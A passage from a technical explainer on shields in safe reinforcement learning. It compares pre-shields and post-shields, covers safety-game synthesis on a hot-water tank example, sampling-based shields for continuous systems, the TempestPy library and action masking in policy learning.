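# Pre-shields and post-shields: placing a safety enforcer before or after a controller

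## Two places to put a safety enforcer

A shield is a component that keeps a controller from taking unsafe actions while the controller runs. The controller can be a hand-written program, a learned policy, or an agent built on a language model. A pre-shield gives the controller a set of allowed actions before it chooses one. A post-shield checks the action the controller has chosen and, if that action is unsafe, executes a safe one instead. Both can enforce the same rules and use the same analysis of the environment, but they differ in what they require of the controller and in which component determines the final action.

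### A controller and its environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shields using a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, regardless of the valve. A heater warms the water, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows exactly. Once a second, something has to decide whether the valve should be open or closed.

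The controller chooses between two actions, "open" and "close". The environment is everything the controller acts on (the tank, the heater, the people drawing hot water). A state describes the environment at one moment. Here it consists of the water level, the valve's position and the time since the valve last moved. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

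In reinforcement learning, an algorithm finds the policy by trial and error. After each action, the environment gives a new state and a numerical reward. For the tank, a natural reward is the negative of the energy used in that second. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

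Learning suits the energy problem because nobody can write down the right answer in advance, but it is poorly suited to the tank's other requirements. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A designer could subtract reward for every overflow, but the algorithm would have to cause some overflows to learn from them. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that, even after training, a controller that follows its best estimates may still choose an unsafe action.

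Shielding therefore takes such requirements out of the reward and states them separately as a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every violation of a safety property occurs within a finite run, and no continuation can repair it. For example, if a tank must never overflow, an overflow at second 40 is a violation whatever happens afterward. "The tank is full at some point" is not a safety property, because the tank may always fill up later and no finite run can prove a violation.

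### One time step under each arrangement

Suppose the tank contains 95 litres, the valve has been closed for ten seconds, and the policy would now open it. The tank would not overflow within the next second. But once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water, bringing the total to 101 litres, more than the tank can hold. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues derive for this tank therefore blocks opening the valve whenever the level is above 93 litres. The shield has to look ahead because the last chance to prevent an accident usually comes well before the accident. An action is safe only if the controller can stay within the rules forever afterwards, whatever the environment does.

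With a pre-shield, the shield runs first. It reads the level and the valve's recent history, determines that only "close" is safe, and passes the set {close} to the controller. The controller reads the same state and picks an action from this set. The environment executes that action and returns a new level and a reward. At 60 litres, the set would have been {open, close}, and the controller could have picked either action.

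With a post-shield, the controller first reads the state and proposes "open", as it would without a shield. The shield reads the state and the proposal, finds the proposal unsafe and sends "close" to the valve instead. At 60 litres, it would have passed on either proposal unchanged. If the controller is still learning, someone must decide whether the reward that follows should be credited to the proposed action or the executed one, a question that a pre-shield avoids.

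When the tank has only two actions, ruling one out leaves no choice, so the example doesn't show how the shield's position affects who makes the final choice. If the valve also has a third position, a trickle of at most 1 litre per second, then both "closed" and "trickle" are safe at 95 litres. Under a pre-shield, the controller always makes the final choice, so it can use whatever it has learned about the heater to pick between them. Under a post-shield, the controller's choice stands only if it is safe. If it proposes "fully open", the shield picks the replacement, and the shield was built from the safety rules and contains no information about energy.

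### The two signatures

A signature states what a function takes in and what it gives out. Write $A$ for the set of actions, $2^A$ for the collection of all subsets of $A$, and $H$ for the set of histories, a history being the sequence of states and actions up to the present state. Then

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}} : H \to 2^{A} \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{post}} : H \times A \to A$$

A pre-shield maps a history to a set of actions. A post-shield maps a history and a proposed action to the action that the environment executes. If $\pi$ is the controller's policy and $h$ is the current history, the executed action is $\pi(h, \sigma_{\text{pre}}(h))$ with a pre-shield and $\sigma_{\text{post}}(h, \pi(h))$ with a post-shield.

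The extra argument in $\pi(h, \sigma_{\text{pre}}(h))$ requires the controller to accept a set of actions as input and never propose anything outside it. *Towards Responsible AI*, the doctoral thesis of Cano Córdoba (2025), calls such a controller "pre-shield-ready". A post-shield doesn't require this, so it can be placed after a finished controller with a fixed policy, which Alshiekh and colleagues consider its big advantage. A pre-shield also has to classify every available action before the controller moves, while a post-shield only has to classify the proposed action and look for another if that one fails.

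Both functions take a history because the current reading alone may not determine which actions are safe. With the tank at 50 litres, "close" is safe if the valve opened a minute ago but forbidden if it opened one second ago. The same is true of rules about speed, acceleration and jerk, which Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) studied in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but will crash if it is moving fast. They proved that a shield for a rule about the $k$-th derivative of position needs to store exactly the last $k$ positions. Many authors include this memory in the state, so their function signatures use states instead of histories. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) do this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, which describes TempestPy, a software library that offers both kinds of shield.

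Each kind of shield can be converted into the other. Let $P(h)$ be the permitted set, the actions that count as safe after history $h$. A pre-shield outputs $P(h)$. A post-shield outputs the proposed action if it belongs to $P(h)$ and some member of $P(h)$ otherwise. Cano and colleagues conclude that the two are the same for the purpose of computing a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse conversion, in which the permitted set contains every action that the post-shield would leave unchanged. This conversion loses information, because the set records which proposals the post-shield would replace but not which actions would replace them. Converting back to a post-shield therefore requires a new replacement rule.

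### Correctness and minimal interference

Any shield, wherever it sits, must meet two requirements, which *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) calls correctness and minimum interference. The paper illustrates both with the traffic lights at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other.

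Correctness means that the combined system keeps the safety property even when the controller on its own would break it. This must hold for every possible controller, so the shield's designer need not analyse the controller's program or neural network. Alshiekh and colleagues add that a correct shield must never leave the controller without any action. Correctness does depend on the abstract model, the simplified description of the environment from which the shield is built. In their proof, a violation can occur only after the environment has behaved in a way that this model rules out. If the tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the threshold of 93 litres would be wrong, and neither kind of shield would prevent the overflow.

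Correctness alone is easy to achieve. A device that holds both traffic lights on red forever satisfies all three rules, but it makes the crossing useless. The second requirement is therefore that the shield should change the controller's behaviour only where this is necessary for safety. At the opposite extreme, a shield that permits everything never interferes, but it is not correct in general.

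Cano Córdoba makes the balance precise by collecting all the histories at which a shield interferes with a given controller. A post-shield interferes at histories where it would replace an action the controller might propose. A pre-shield interferes at histories where the controller, left unrestricted, might pick an action outside the allowed set. A shield is minimally correct if it is correct and, for every controller, interferes only at histories where every other correct shield also interferes. Under these definitions, an engineer can count a post-shield's interventions from a log of proposed and executed actions, but counting a pre-shield's also requires knowing what the controller would have done without the restriction.

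For safety properties on a finite model, the thesis proves that a minimally correct shield exists whenever safety is achievable. Only one pre-shield is minimally correct. Minimally correct post-shields all intervene in the same situations but may substitute different actions, so the designer can choose the replacement action.

For requirements that are not safety properties, a shield that interferes only when necessary may not exist. Suppose a controller has two actions, $a$ and $b$, and must take $a$ at least once. A correct shield cannot let $b$ through forever, so if the controller keeps choosing $b$, the shield must force an $a$ at some step $k$. But a controller that chooses $b$ through step $k$ and $a$ afterwards would have met the requirement without the shield. Making the shield wait longer does not solve the problem, because another controller could choose its first $a$ later still.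 This is one reason the literature on shields is mostly about safety properties.

### Where the idea and the names come from

Restricting a controller's options in advance is older than the word "shield". In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham founded supervisory control, a theory of systems that change through sudden events, such as production lines and databases. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* surveys its first results. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which an outside component can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. A supervisor observes the events so far and disables some of the controllable ones to keep the system within its specification. Disabling every controllable event would often satisfy the specification, so the goal is a maximally permissive supervisor, which leaves the system as much freedom as the specification allows.

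Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the inventors of supervisory control chose the word "supervisor" for a "disabling agent" to distinguish it from a controller, which is conventionally a "forcing agent". A pre-shield is a disabling agent in this sense. Wonham and his coauthors also recall that supervisory control met with indifference and some hostility. One reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper was published only by the third journal it was submitted to.

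The post-shield descends from a computer security tool, the monitor that watches a running program. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out exactly which policies such a monitor can enforce. According to Bloem and colleagues, Schneider's monitor halts the program when a violation occurs. Later designs could suppress or insert actions, or hold actions back until the run had proved safe.

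None of these remedies suited the hardware that Bloem and colleagues had in mind. A traffic-light circuit must output a signal at every time step, so it cannot stop, skip a step or wait for later events. Their shield therefore reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects a wrong output immediately. They intended it for designs too complex to verify in full and for third-party components whose source code the buyer never gets.

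That first shield was a post-shield, designed on the assumption that the controller was probably correct and would rarely err. When a violation became unavoidable, the shield could deviate from the controller's output for at most $k$ consecutive steps before returning control. If a second violation occurred during that recovery period, the shield switched to a fail-safe mode that guaranteed correctness but no longer kept deviations small.

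A learning algorithm that explores at random makes mistakes frequently. Alshiekh and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the hardware shields, adapted shields for reinforcement learning. Their shields have no recovery period. They forbid an action exactly when, according to the abstract model, it could lead to a violation that the controller could no longer prevent. The same paper introduced the choice of location. It called a shield placed before the learning agent "preemptive" and one placed after it "post-posed". Most later authors write "pre-shield" and "post-shield".

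### Position and phase

In the shorter names, "pre" and "post" can mean two different things. In the older usage, they refer to position, before or after the controller's choice. Pranger and Könighofer use them this way, and their library can run either kind of shield during or after training. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) likewise defines post-shielding to mean that the agent chooses first and the shield then checks the choice. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the original terms, "preemptive" and "post-posed", and treats the time of use as a separate matter, so either kind of shield can be used in training or in deployment.

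Other authors use the terms to distinguish whether a shield is used before or after the controller has finished learning. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) defines pre-shielding as using a shield during learning and post-shielding as using it during deployment. The paper's shield takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute, so it is a post-shield by position. The paper describes it as usable as either a pre-shield or a post-shield, which is consistent with its definitions.

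The two usages agree on two of the four possible combinations and contradict each other on the rest:

| Where the shield acts | When it is active | Name by position | Name by phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | During training | Pre-shield | Pre-shield |
| Before the choice | Only at deployment | Pre-shield | Post-shield |
| After the choice | During training | Post-shield | Pre-shield |
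| After the choice | Only at deployment | Post-shield | Post-shield |

The confusion matters most when someone compares pre-shields with post-shields. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found that pre-shielding outperformed post-shielding. Its pre-shield offers the learner only safe actions from the start of training, while its post-shield corrects a controller that was trained without a shield. These set-ups, in the first and last rows of the table, differ in both position and phase, so the better result may come more from training under a shield than from where the shield acts.

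From here on, "pre-shield" and "post-shield" refer only to a shield's position, and separate words describe the phase in which it is active. For example, a shield that corrects a learner's actions during training is a post-shield active in training, even if its inventors called it something else.

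## Computing which actions are safe

A shield needs the set of permitted actions for the current situation, whether it gives that set to the controller or checks the controller's proposed action against it. Designers normally compute these sets in advance for all situations, using the safety property and the abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues do this by solving a game between the controller and the environment. The controller loses if the safety property is ever violated, and an action is permitted if the controller can still guarantee a win after taking it. Their hot-water tank example is small enough to work through by hand.

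### From rules to an automaton

The computation starts from a formula. Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time: $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, and $X\varphi$ means that it holds at the next step. With one step per second, the tank's rules are

$$G(\text{level} > 0) \;\wedge\; G(\text{level} < 100)$$
$$\wedge\; G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$
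$$\wedge\; G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)$$

Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed one step later, it must stay closed for two more steps, or three seconds in all. The last line is the same rule for opening the valve.

A program then translates the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that changes state as it reads the water level and the valve setting. It enters an error state as soon as a run breaks a rule. The tank's automaton has six other states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and how long it has been in that position. In two of them, the valve has held its position for at least three seconds, and the controller may move it. In the other four, the valve moved one or two seconds ago, and moving it again leads to the error state.

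This automaton distinguishes only three ranges of the level (below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres) and treats the lowest and highest as violations. It is therefore stricter than the formula by one litre at each end.

For complicated rules, the translation can require more computation than any other step. Alechina and Logan note in their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that the automaton's size can be double exponential in the length of the formula, on the order of $2^{2^n}$ for a formula of length $n$. The finished shield can be equally large.

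### The environment as an opponent

The automaton contains the rules, and the abstract model describes how the water level can change. In the model, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the tank into 100 bands of one litre each. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second, so the level can stay in the same band or rise by one or two. While the valve is closed, it can stay in the same band or fall by one. The model leaves out the heater and its energy use. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that such omissions often make the computation feasible. For example, a shield that keeps a delivery drone from hitting buildings doesn't need information about the drone's destination.

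The model also leaves out probabilities and lists only which changes are possible. It must be conservative, meaning that it must include everything the real tank can do, but it may also include behaviour that the real tank never shows.

Combining the model with the automaton gives the game. Pairing each of the 100 bands with each of the six automaton states makes 600 game states, and two special states bring the total to 602. In each round, the controller chooses a valve setting and the environment chooses any change in level that the model allows. Treating the environment as an opponent covers everything it might do, even though the people drawing hot water aren't trying to empty the tank.

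The game has two special states, the error state and one that Alshiekh and colleagues call "paradise". The game enters paradise if the environment does something the model rules out, such as raising the level by five litres in one second, and from then on the controller wins whatever it does. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". The reason for it is that a shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. If impossible events counted as losses, the environment could force a loss at any moment, and no shield would exist. But every action counts as safe in paradise, so a shield built exactly this way stops restricting the controller as soon as its model proves wrong. To avoid this, an engineer can treat an impossible observation as an alarm and switch to a fallback.

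### Working backward from violations

The next step is to find the winning region, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. Write $T(g,a)$ for the set of states that can follow when the controller takes action $a$ in game state $g$, and let $W_0$ be the set of all states except the error state. Then compute

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, g \in W_i \;:\; T(g,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

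Each round removes the states in which every action might lead to a state that an earlier round removed. The game is finite and no round adds states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region $W$, which is called a fixpoint because another round would leave it unchanged.

Alechina and Logan illustrate the procedure with states 0, 1 and 2, of which only state 2 is a violation. The first round removes state 1 because the environment can force the game from there into state 2 whatever the controller does. In state 0, the controller can remain there by choosing "stay". The winning region is therefore {0}, and "stay" is the only safe action in it.

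In the tank, the first round removes states where the water level is very high or very low. If the valve opened one or two seconds ago and the level is 97 litres or more, the valve has to stay open and the water could rise above 99 in the next second. If the valve closed one or two seconds ago and the level is below 2 litres, it has to stay closed and the water could fall below 1. The second round removes the states from which these are unavoidable: the valve opened one second ago and the level is between 95 and 97, or it closed one second ago and the level is between 2 and 3. A third round removes no more states. Of all the game states with a level between 1 and 99 litres, nine are losing.

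The shield permits an action if every state that could follow lies in the winning region:

$$P(g) = \{\, a \;:\; T(g,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

This gives a threshold of 93 litres for opening the valve, since up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close again, bringing the level to 99. With exact readings and the formula's own limit of 100 litres, opening would be safe at any level below 94. The threshold is one litre lower because the automaton's readings are coarse. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the level must be at least 4 litres before the valve may close.

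| Valve position | Water level | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 1 to 2 litres | {open} |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 2 to 93 litres | {open, close} |
| Closed for at least 3 seconds | 93 to 99 litres | {close} |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 1 to 4 litres | {open} |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 4 to 97 litres | {open, close} |
| Open for at least 3 seconds | 97 to 99 litres | {close} |
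| Moved 1 or 2 seconds ago | Any level in the winning region | Current position only |

The limits depend on the valve's position. At 95 litres, a closed valve must stay closed, but a valve that has been open for a while may stay open for another second, because the controller can still close it after that. When the level drops below 2 litres, a closed valve must open, and the shield then keeps it open until the water reaches 4 litres.

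Solving the game takes time proportional to its size. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second, and shields for a robot on a 9-by-9 grid and for a simulated car in two seconds each. Size becomes a problem when the rules require a longer memory. For a rule about the $k$-th derivative of position, such as a limit on speed ($k=1$) or acceleration ($k=2$), the algorithm of Cano and colleagues takes time proportional to $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$, where $|S|$ is the number of positions and $|A|$ the number of actions, so each further derivative multiplies the time by $|S|$. When a system has both a speed limit and an acceleration limit, Cano and colleagues save time by solving the game for speed first and discarding every history that already loses that game.

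### Why the shield cannot permit more

A shield that permits exactly the actions in $P(g)$ is maximally permissive. Cano and colleagues call a winning strategy maximally permissive if it allows every run that any other winning strategy allows. Such a strategy exists in a safety game because permitting one safe action does not make another unsafe. If one correct shield permits opening the valve in some state and another permits closing it, a shield that permits both is also correct, since either action keeps the system in the winning region. This no longer holds if the designer accepts a small risk of violation, because risks taken at different moments add up.

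Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. Suppose it forbids action $a$ after some history. Then the environment in the game can force a violation after $a$, using only behaviour that the abstract model allows. The proof uses the model to construct a second environment, consistent with the history so far, in which every observation that the model allows next has the same positive probability. Because the rules form a safety property, the forced violation comes within a finite number of steps, each of which has a positive probability in the constructed environment. If the controller took $a$, a violation would therefore have a positive probability whatever the controller did next, so a shield that must be correct in every environment that fits the model has to forbid $a$.

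Which actions the shield allows depends on the model, as its correctness does. If the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring the level to at most 98.5 litres. The shield still forbids this because the model allows an inflow of 2 litres per second. An engineer who measures the inflow and narrows the model gets a more permissive shield from the same computation.

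The proof also requires only a positive probability, however small. The shield rules out 94 litres even if the inflow almost never reaches its maximum for three seconds in a row while nobody draws water. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this worst-case view as possibly overly conservative but necessary for an absolute guarantee.

### One permitted set, two shields

Up to this point nothing in the computation depends on where the shield will sit. As formulas, the two shields that Cano and colleagues derive from one permitted set are

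$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(h) = P(h), \qquad \sigma_{\text{post}}(h,a) = \begin{cases} \{a\} & \text{if } a \in P(h) \\ P(h) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Their post-shield returns all possible replacements and leaves the choice among them to the designer. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any choice that is fixed in advance.

A pre-shield and a post-shield that come from the same computation can behave differently with the same controller. Let $\xi(h)$ be the set of actions the controller might choose after history $h$. With a pre-shield, Cano and colleagues define the possible actions as the intersection $\xi(h) \cap P(h)$. With a post-shield, they define them as the union of $\sigma_{\text{post}}(h,a)$ over all $a$ in $\xi(h)$.

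If the tank is at 95 litres and the valve has been closed for ten seconds, a finished program that would always open the valve has no action under a pre-shield, because its only choice, {open}, is outside the permitted set, {close}. Under a post-shield, the valve closes. If the valve also has a trickle setting, the permitted set becomes {close, trickle}. A controller that might choose either "open" or "trickle" can then only trickle under a pre-shield, while a post-shield may also close the valve, which the controller would never have chosen.

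Pre-shields and post-shields can also produce different action probabilities. Suppose a learned controller would open the valve with probability 0.6, let it trickle with probability 0.3 and close it with probability 0.1. If opening is forbidden, a pre-shielded controller can drop that option and rescale the rest, so it trickles 75 percent of the time and closes the valve 25 percent of the time. A post-shield that always replaces "open" with "close" gives 30 percent trickle and 70 percent close. Both are equally safe, but their energy use could differ considerably.

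Heck and colleagues define a post-shield that avoids this discrepancy. It receives the controller's whole probability distribution before an action is drawn, and rescales the probabilities of the safe actions so that they sum to one. In the example, it would produce the same 75 and 25 percent as the pre-shield. If the controller assigns zero probability to every safe action, the shield chooses among the safe actions with equal probability.

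A shield allows a policy if it leaves every choice of that policy unchanged. A pre-shield and a post-shield built from the same permitted set allow exactly the same policies. They differ only in how they handle policies that would sometimes act unsafely, which are the policies that make a shield necessary.

### Sampling when the states are continuous

The tank's game is finite because its model rounds the level to whole litres and a few simple inequalities describe the flow. Many physical systems have continuous states, sudden jumps and differential equations that nobody can solve exactly. For such systems, Brorholt and colleagues (2023) divide the states into cells and estimate the transitions between cells by simulation.

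The running example is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit it, and a hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. The ball keeps 85 to 97 percent of its speed at each bounce. The player must never let the ball come to rest, which in the model means a height of at most 1 centimetre and a speed of at most 1 metre per second.

A state consists of a height and a velocity. The method divides this two-dimensional space into a grid of cells with side $\gamma$, called the granularity. One cell leads to another under an action if at least one state in the first can reach a state in the second. The backward computation then runs on the cells as it does on the tank's bands. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is safe on the grid is also safe for the real-valued system, provided the list of transitions is complete.

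Completing the list is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it exactly for general nonlinear systems. The method therefore places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, which makes $n^2$ points for the ball, and simulates each point for one period. It adds every cell that a simulation reaches to the list. To account for the random loss of speed, it can sample the loss as an additional dimension or assume the worst case, in which the ball loses the most speed.

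Simulation can miss transitions but cannot invent them. A missing transition gives the environment fewer options in the game than it has in reality, so a losing cell may look safe and the shield may permit too much. A rigorous alternative is a reachability tool such as JuliaReach, which computes a set that certainly contains all possible successors. It errs in the opposite direction. The resulting shield is safe, but it may forbid harmless actions, and the computation may fail to find any safe strategy. Brorholt and colleagues tried both methods on the ball:

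| Method | Granularity | Setting | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found in testing |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 2 points per dimension | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
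| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

At granularity 0.02, JuliaReach could not establish that a safe strategy exists. At 0.01, with a finer time step, it took 41 hours, while sampling with four points took 19 minutes. The two shields largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more restrictive. The ball's equations of motion are linear, which makes JuliaReach's rigorous method comparatively fast, so the difference in computing time would probably be larger for more complicated systems.

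### What a million clean runs establish

The sampling outcomes in the table come from a stress test in which an agent that chose its actions at random played the game for a million episodes, with the sampled shield as a post-shield. Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and would then rarely test the shield.

A single unsafe run proves that failure is possible, and one such run showed that two points per dimension were too few at granularity 0.02. Runs without a violation only put an upper limit on the probability of failure, which for $N$ independent runs is about $5.3/N$ at the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval. For a million episodes, that is 5.3 in a million, or at least 99.9995 percent safety. The paper reports 99.9995 percent for its other test systems but 99.9999 percent for the ball, which a million runs cannot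 support. An episode lasts 120 seconds, so a machine running continuously would complete about 263,000 a year and, at the upper end of the interval, fail more than once in that time.

That bound also applies only to the controller tested. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the sampling method into an automatic tool and simulated the ball with different controllers. One that chose at random among the permitted actions hit the ball more often than necessary. A controller trained to use fewer hits may let the ball sink closer to the edge of the winning region, where a missing transition would do the most damage. A random controller may therefore test that edge less thoroughly than the controller that will be deployed. The paper also tested the trained controller and found no unsafe run in 10,000, which puts the probability of failure below about 0.05 percent.

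The 2023 paper's results for a voltage converter are a further reason for caution. On a coarse grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield that passed the million-episode test. With three or four points, the computation found more transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe. Every transition found by simulation can occur, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some. That shield may still be safe, because a coarse grid overestimates what the environment can do, but the test is the only evidence that it is. On finer grids, all three sampling densities produced shields that passed.

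The test also cannot reveal an error in the model, because the same simulator generates both the shield's transitions and the test episodes. If the real ball loses more speed in a bounce than the simulated one, running a million simulated episodes will not reveal the difference.

### Keeping the grid manageable

A finer grid can make the shield more permissive, but the number of cells grows quickly. Halving the side of the ball's cells from 0.02 to 0.01 quadruples their number, from 900,000 to 3.6 million, and the growth is steeper with more dimensions. If the grid is too coarse, the computation may find no safe action anywhere.

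The Uppaal Coshy tool reduces the storage this requires. Neighbouring cells often have the same set of permitted actions, so the tool merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. For the ball, this reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds without changing what the shield permits. Merging makes the shield small enough for a modest processor that controls a machine, but it doesn't speed up solving the game because it happens afterwards.

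Some of the tool's settings affect safety. The tool samples outcomes randomly, whereas the 2023 method sampled them systematically, so it can miss rare cases unless the user has it repeat each simulation often enough. The user can also leave variables out of the grid to save time, but omitting one that matters for safety can make the shield unsound. The user also chooses whether ball heights and speeds outside the grid count as safe or unsafe. Counting them as safe makes the shield more permissive, while counting them as unsafe makes it forbid hitting a ball that is already moving fast. Each choice defines a different game, and each resulting shield is maximally permissive for its own game.

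A better choice of coordinates reduces the number of cells in the grid. In an example from *Uppaal Coshy*, the grid for the ball uses mechanical energy per kilogram, $e = 9.81p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$, instead of the height $p$. Only a hit can add energy, and a hit works only at 4 metres or more, where the energy is at least 39.24. A ball with less energy than that can bounce for some time, but it will never again rise high enough to be hit. The edge of the winning region therefore roughly follows a line of constant energy. This edge is nearly straight on a grid of energy and velocity, whereas on a grid of height and velocity it is a curve that takes many small cells to trace. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), which introduced the technique, argues that shield synthesis will be infeasible for many practical systems without it. In two of the paper's three case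 studies, finding good coordinates required knowledge of the particular system, and a general method was still future work.

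## Building a pre-shield: limiting the choice in advance

Solving the safety game gives the designer a table of the actions permitted in each state of the abstract model. A pre-shield looks up the current state in this table before each decision and passes the permitted set to the controller. The lookup is easy, but it is harder to work out which state the environment is in and to build a controller that chooses only from the permitted set.

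### One step of the loop

For the hot-water tank, the shield and the controller go through five steps every second:

1. The shield translates the observation into a state of the abstract model. Suppose the sensors report 95.3 litres, a valve that closed ten seconds ago and a water temperature of 58 degrees. The shield puts the level in the band from 95 to 96 litres, reduces "ten seconds" to "at least three" and drops the temperature, which has no bearing on the safety rules.
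2. The shield looks up the permitted set for that state, {close}.
3. It passes the set to the controller as an action mask, a list with one yes-or-no value per action: no for "open" and yes for "close".
4. The controller chooses an action that the mask allows, and the valve executes it.
5. The shield reads which action the controller chose and updates its own state.

Without the fifth step, the shield would have no record that the valve had just moved and might let it move again too soon. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore build the pre-shield as a finite-state machine that reads its input in two parts. The permitted set depends on the machine's current state and the latest observation. The machine's next state also depends on the action, which the controller chooses only after the shield has produced the set.

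The learner also receives the shield's state as an extra input, because it would misjudge the value of its actions if it had only the water level and not the valve's recent history.

### The same loop in TempestPy

TempestPy is Pranger and Könighofer's Python library for using Tempest, a C++ program that computes shields for probabilistic models. Users previously had to parse Tempest's lookup table and connect it to their learning software by hand. TempestPy does this for them through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

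The first phase takes place once, before training. The user describes the environment in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and writes a query such as `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`. This query asks for the lowest probability, over all ways of acting, of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. An object called `ShieldFactory` then computes the risk of every action $a$ in every state $s$:

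$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s', h-1)$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps in the query, and $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ in the remaining steps. The user also sets a threshold $\delta$, and the permitted set contains every action whose risk is at most $\delta$. When $\delta$ is above zero, this set can include actions with some risk, which the safety game of the previous section rules out.

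The second phase runs during training or deployment. The user supplies a translation function, which turns each observation into a Python dictionary with a value for every variable in the PRISM model. `PreShieldWrapper`, a layer around the environment, calls this function at every step, finds the permitted actions and provides them as a Boolean mask. The learning algorithm must support action masks. Pranger and Könighofer used MaskablePPO, a variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO).

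The wrapper computes the abstract state from each observation alone, so the chosen action affects the next mask only through the next observation. In the tank, the observation would have to include the time since the valve last moved. If the sensors do not report this time, the user's code has to track it.

Pranger and Könighofer also provide MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds in which the function `write_prism()` generates the model from the environment, so users don't have to write a translation function. In one of these worlds, the agent walks past lava on slippery tiles, which push it sideways with a probability of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.01 or 0.001, the shield keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava. A Python script generates the model, computes the shield and wraps the environment in three steps.

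For any other environment, the user still has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer regard as the main remaining obstacle. Users must also compile Tempest from source before installation, as Pranger explains in the *TempestPy* README.

### What a mask does to a policy

A mask rescales a policy's probabilities in the way described earlier for the valve with a trickle setting. For a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, forbidding the first action leaves 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two. In general, for a permitted set $P(s)$,

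$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in P(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{if } a \in P(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The ratio between the permitted actions stays at 3 to 2, so the controller keeps its preferences among them. But masking can magnify weak preferences. If the original probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, forbidding the first action raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The controller then acts on a preference that may reflect very little experience.

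A neural network usually outputs a score, or logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The usual way to mask a forbidden action is to replace its score with a very large negative number before the softmax. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give $-10^8$ as an example. Replacing the score with zero would not work, because $e^0$ is 1 and the action would keep a substantial probability.

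### Masks in learning algorithms

Policy-gradient algorithms, such as PPO, make an action more likely if it led to a better result than expected. They do this by following the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability. This gradient is one minus the action's probability for the chosen action's score, and minus the corresponding action's probability for every other score.

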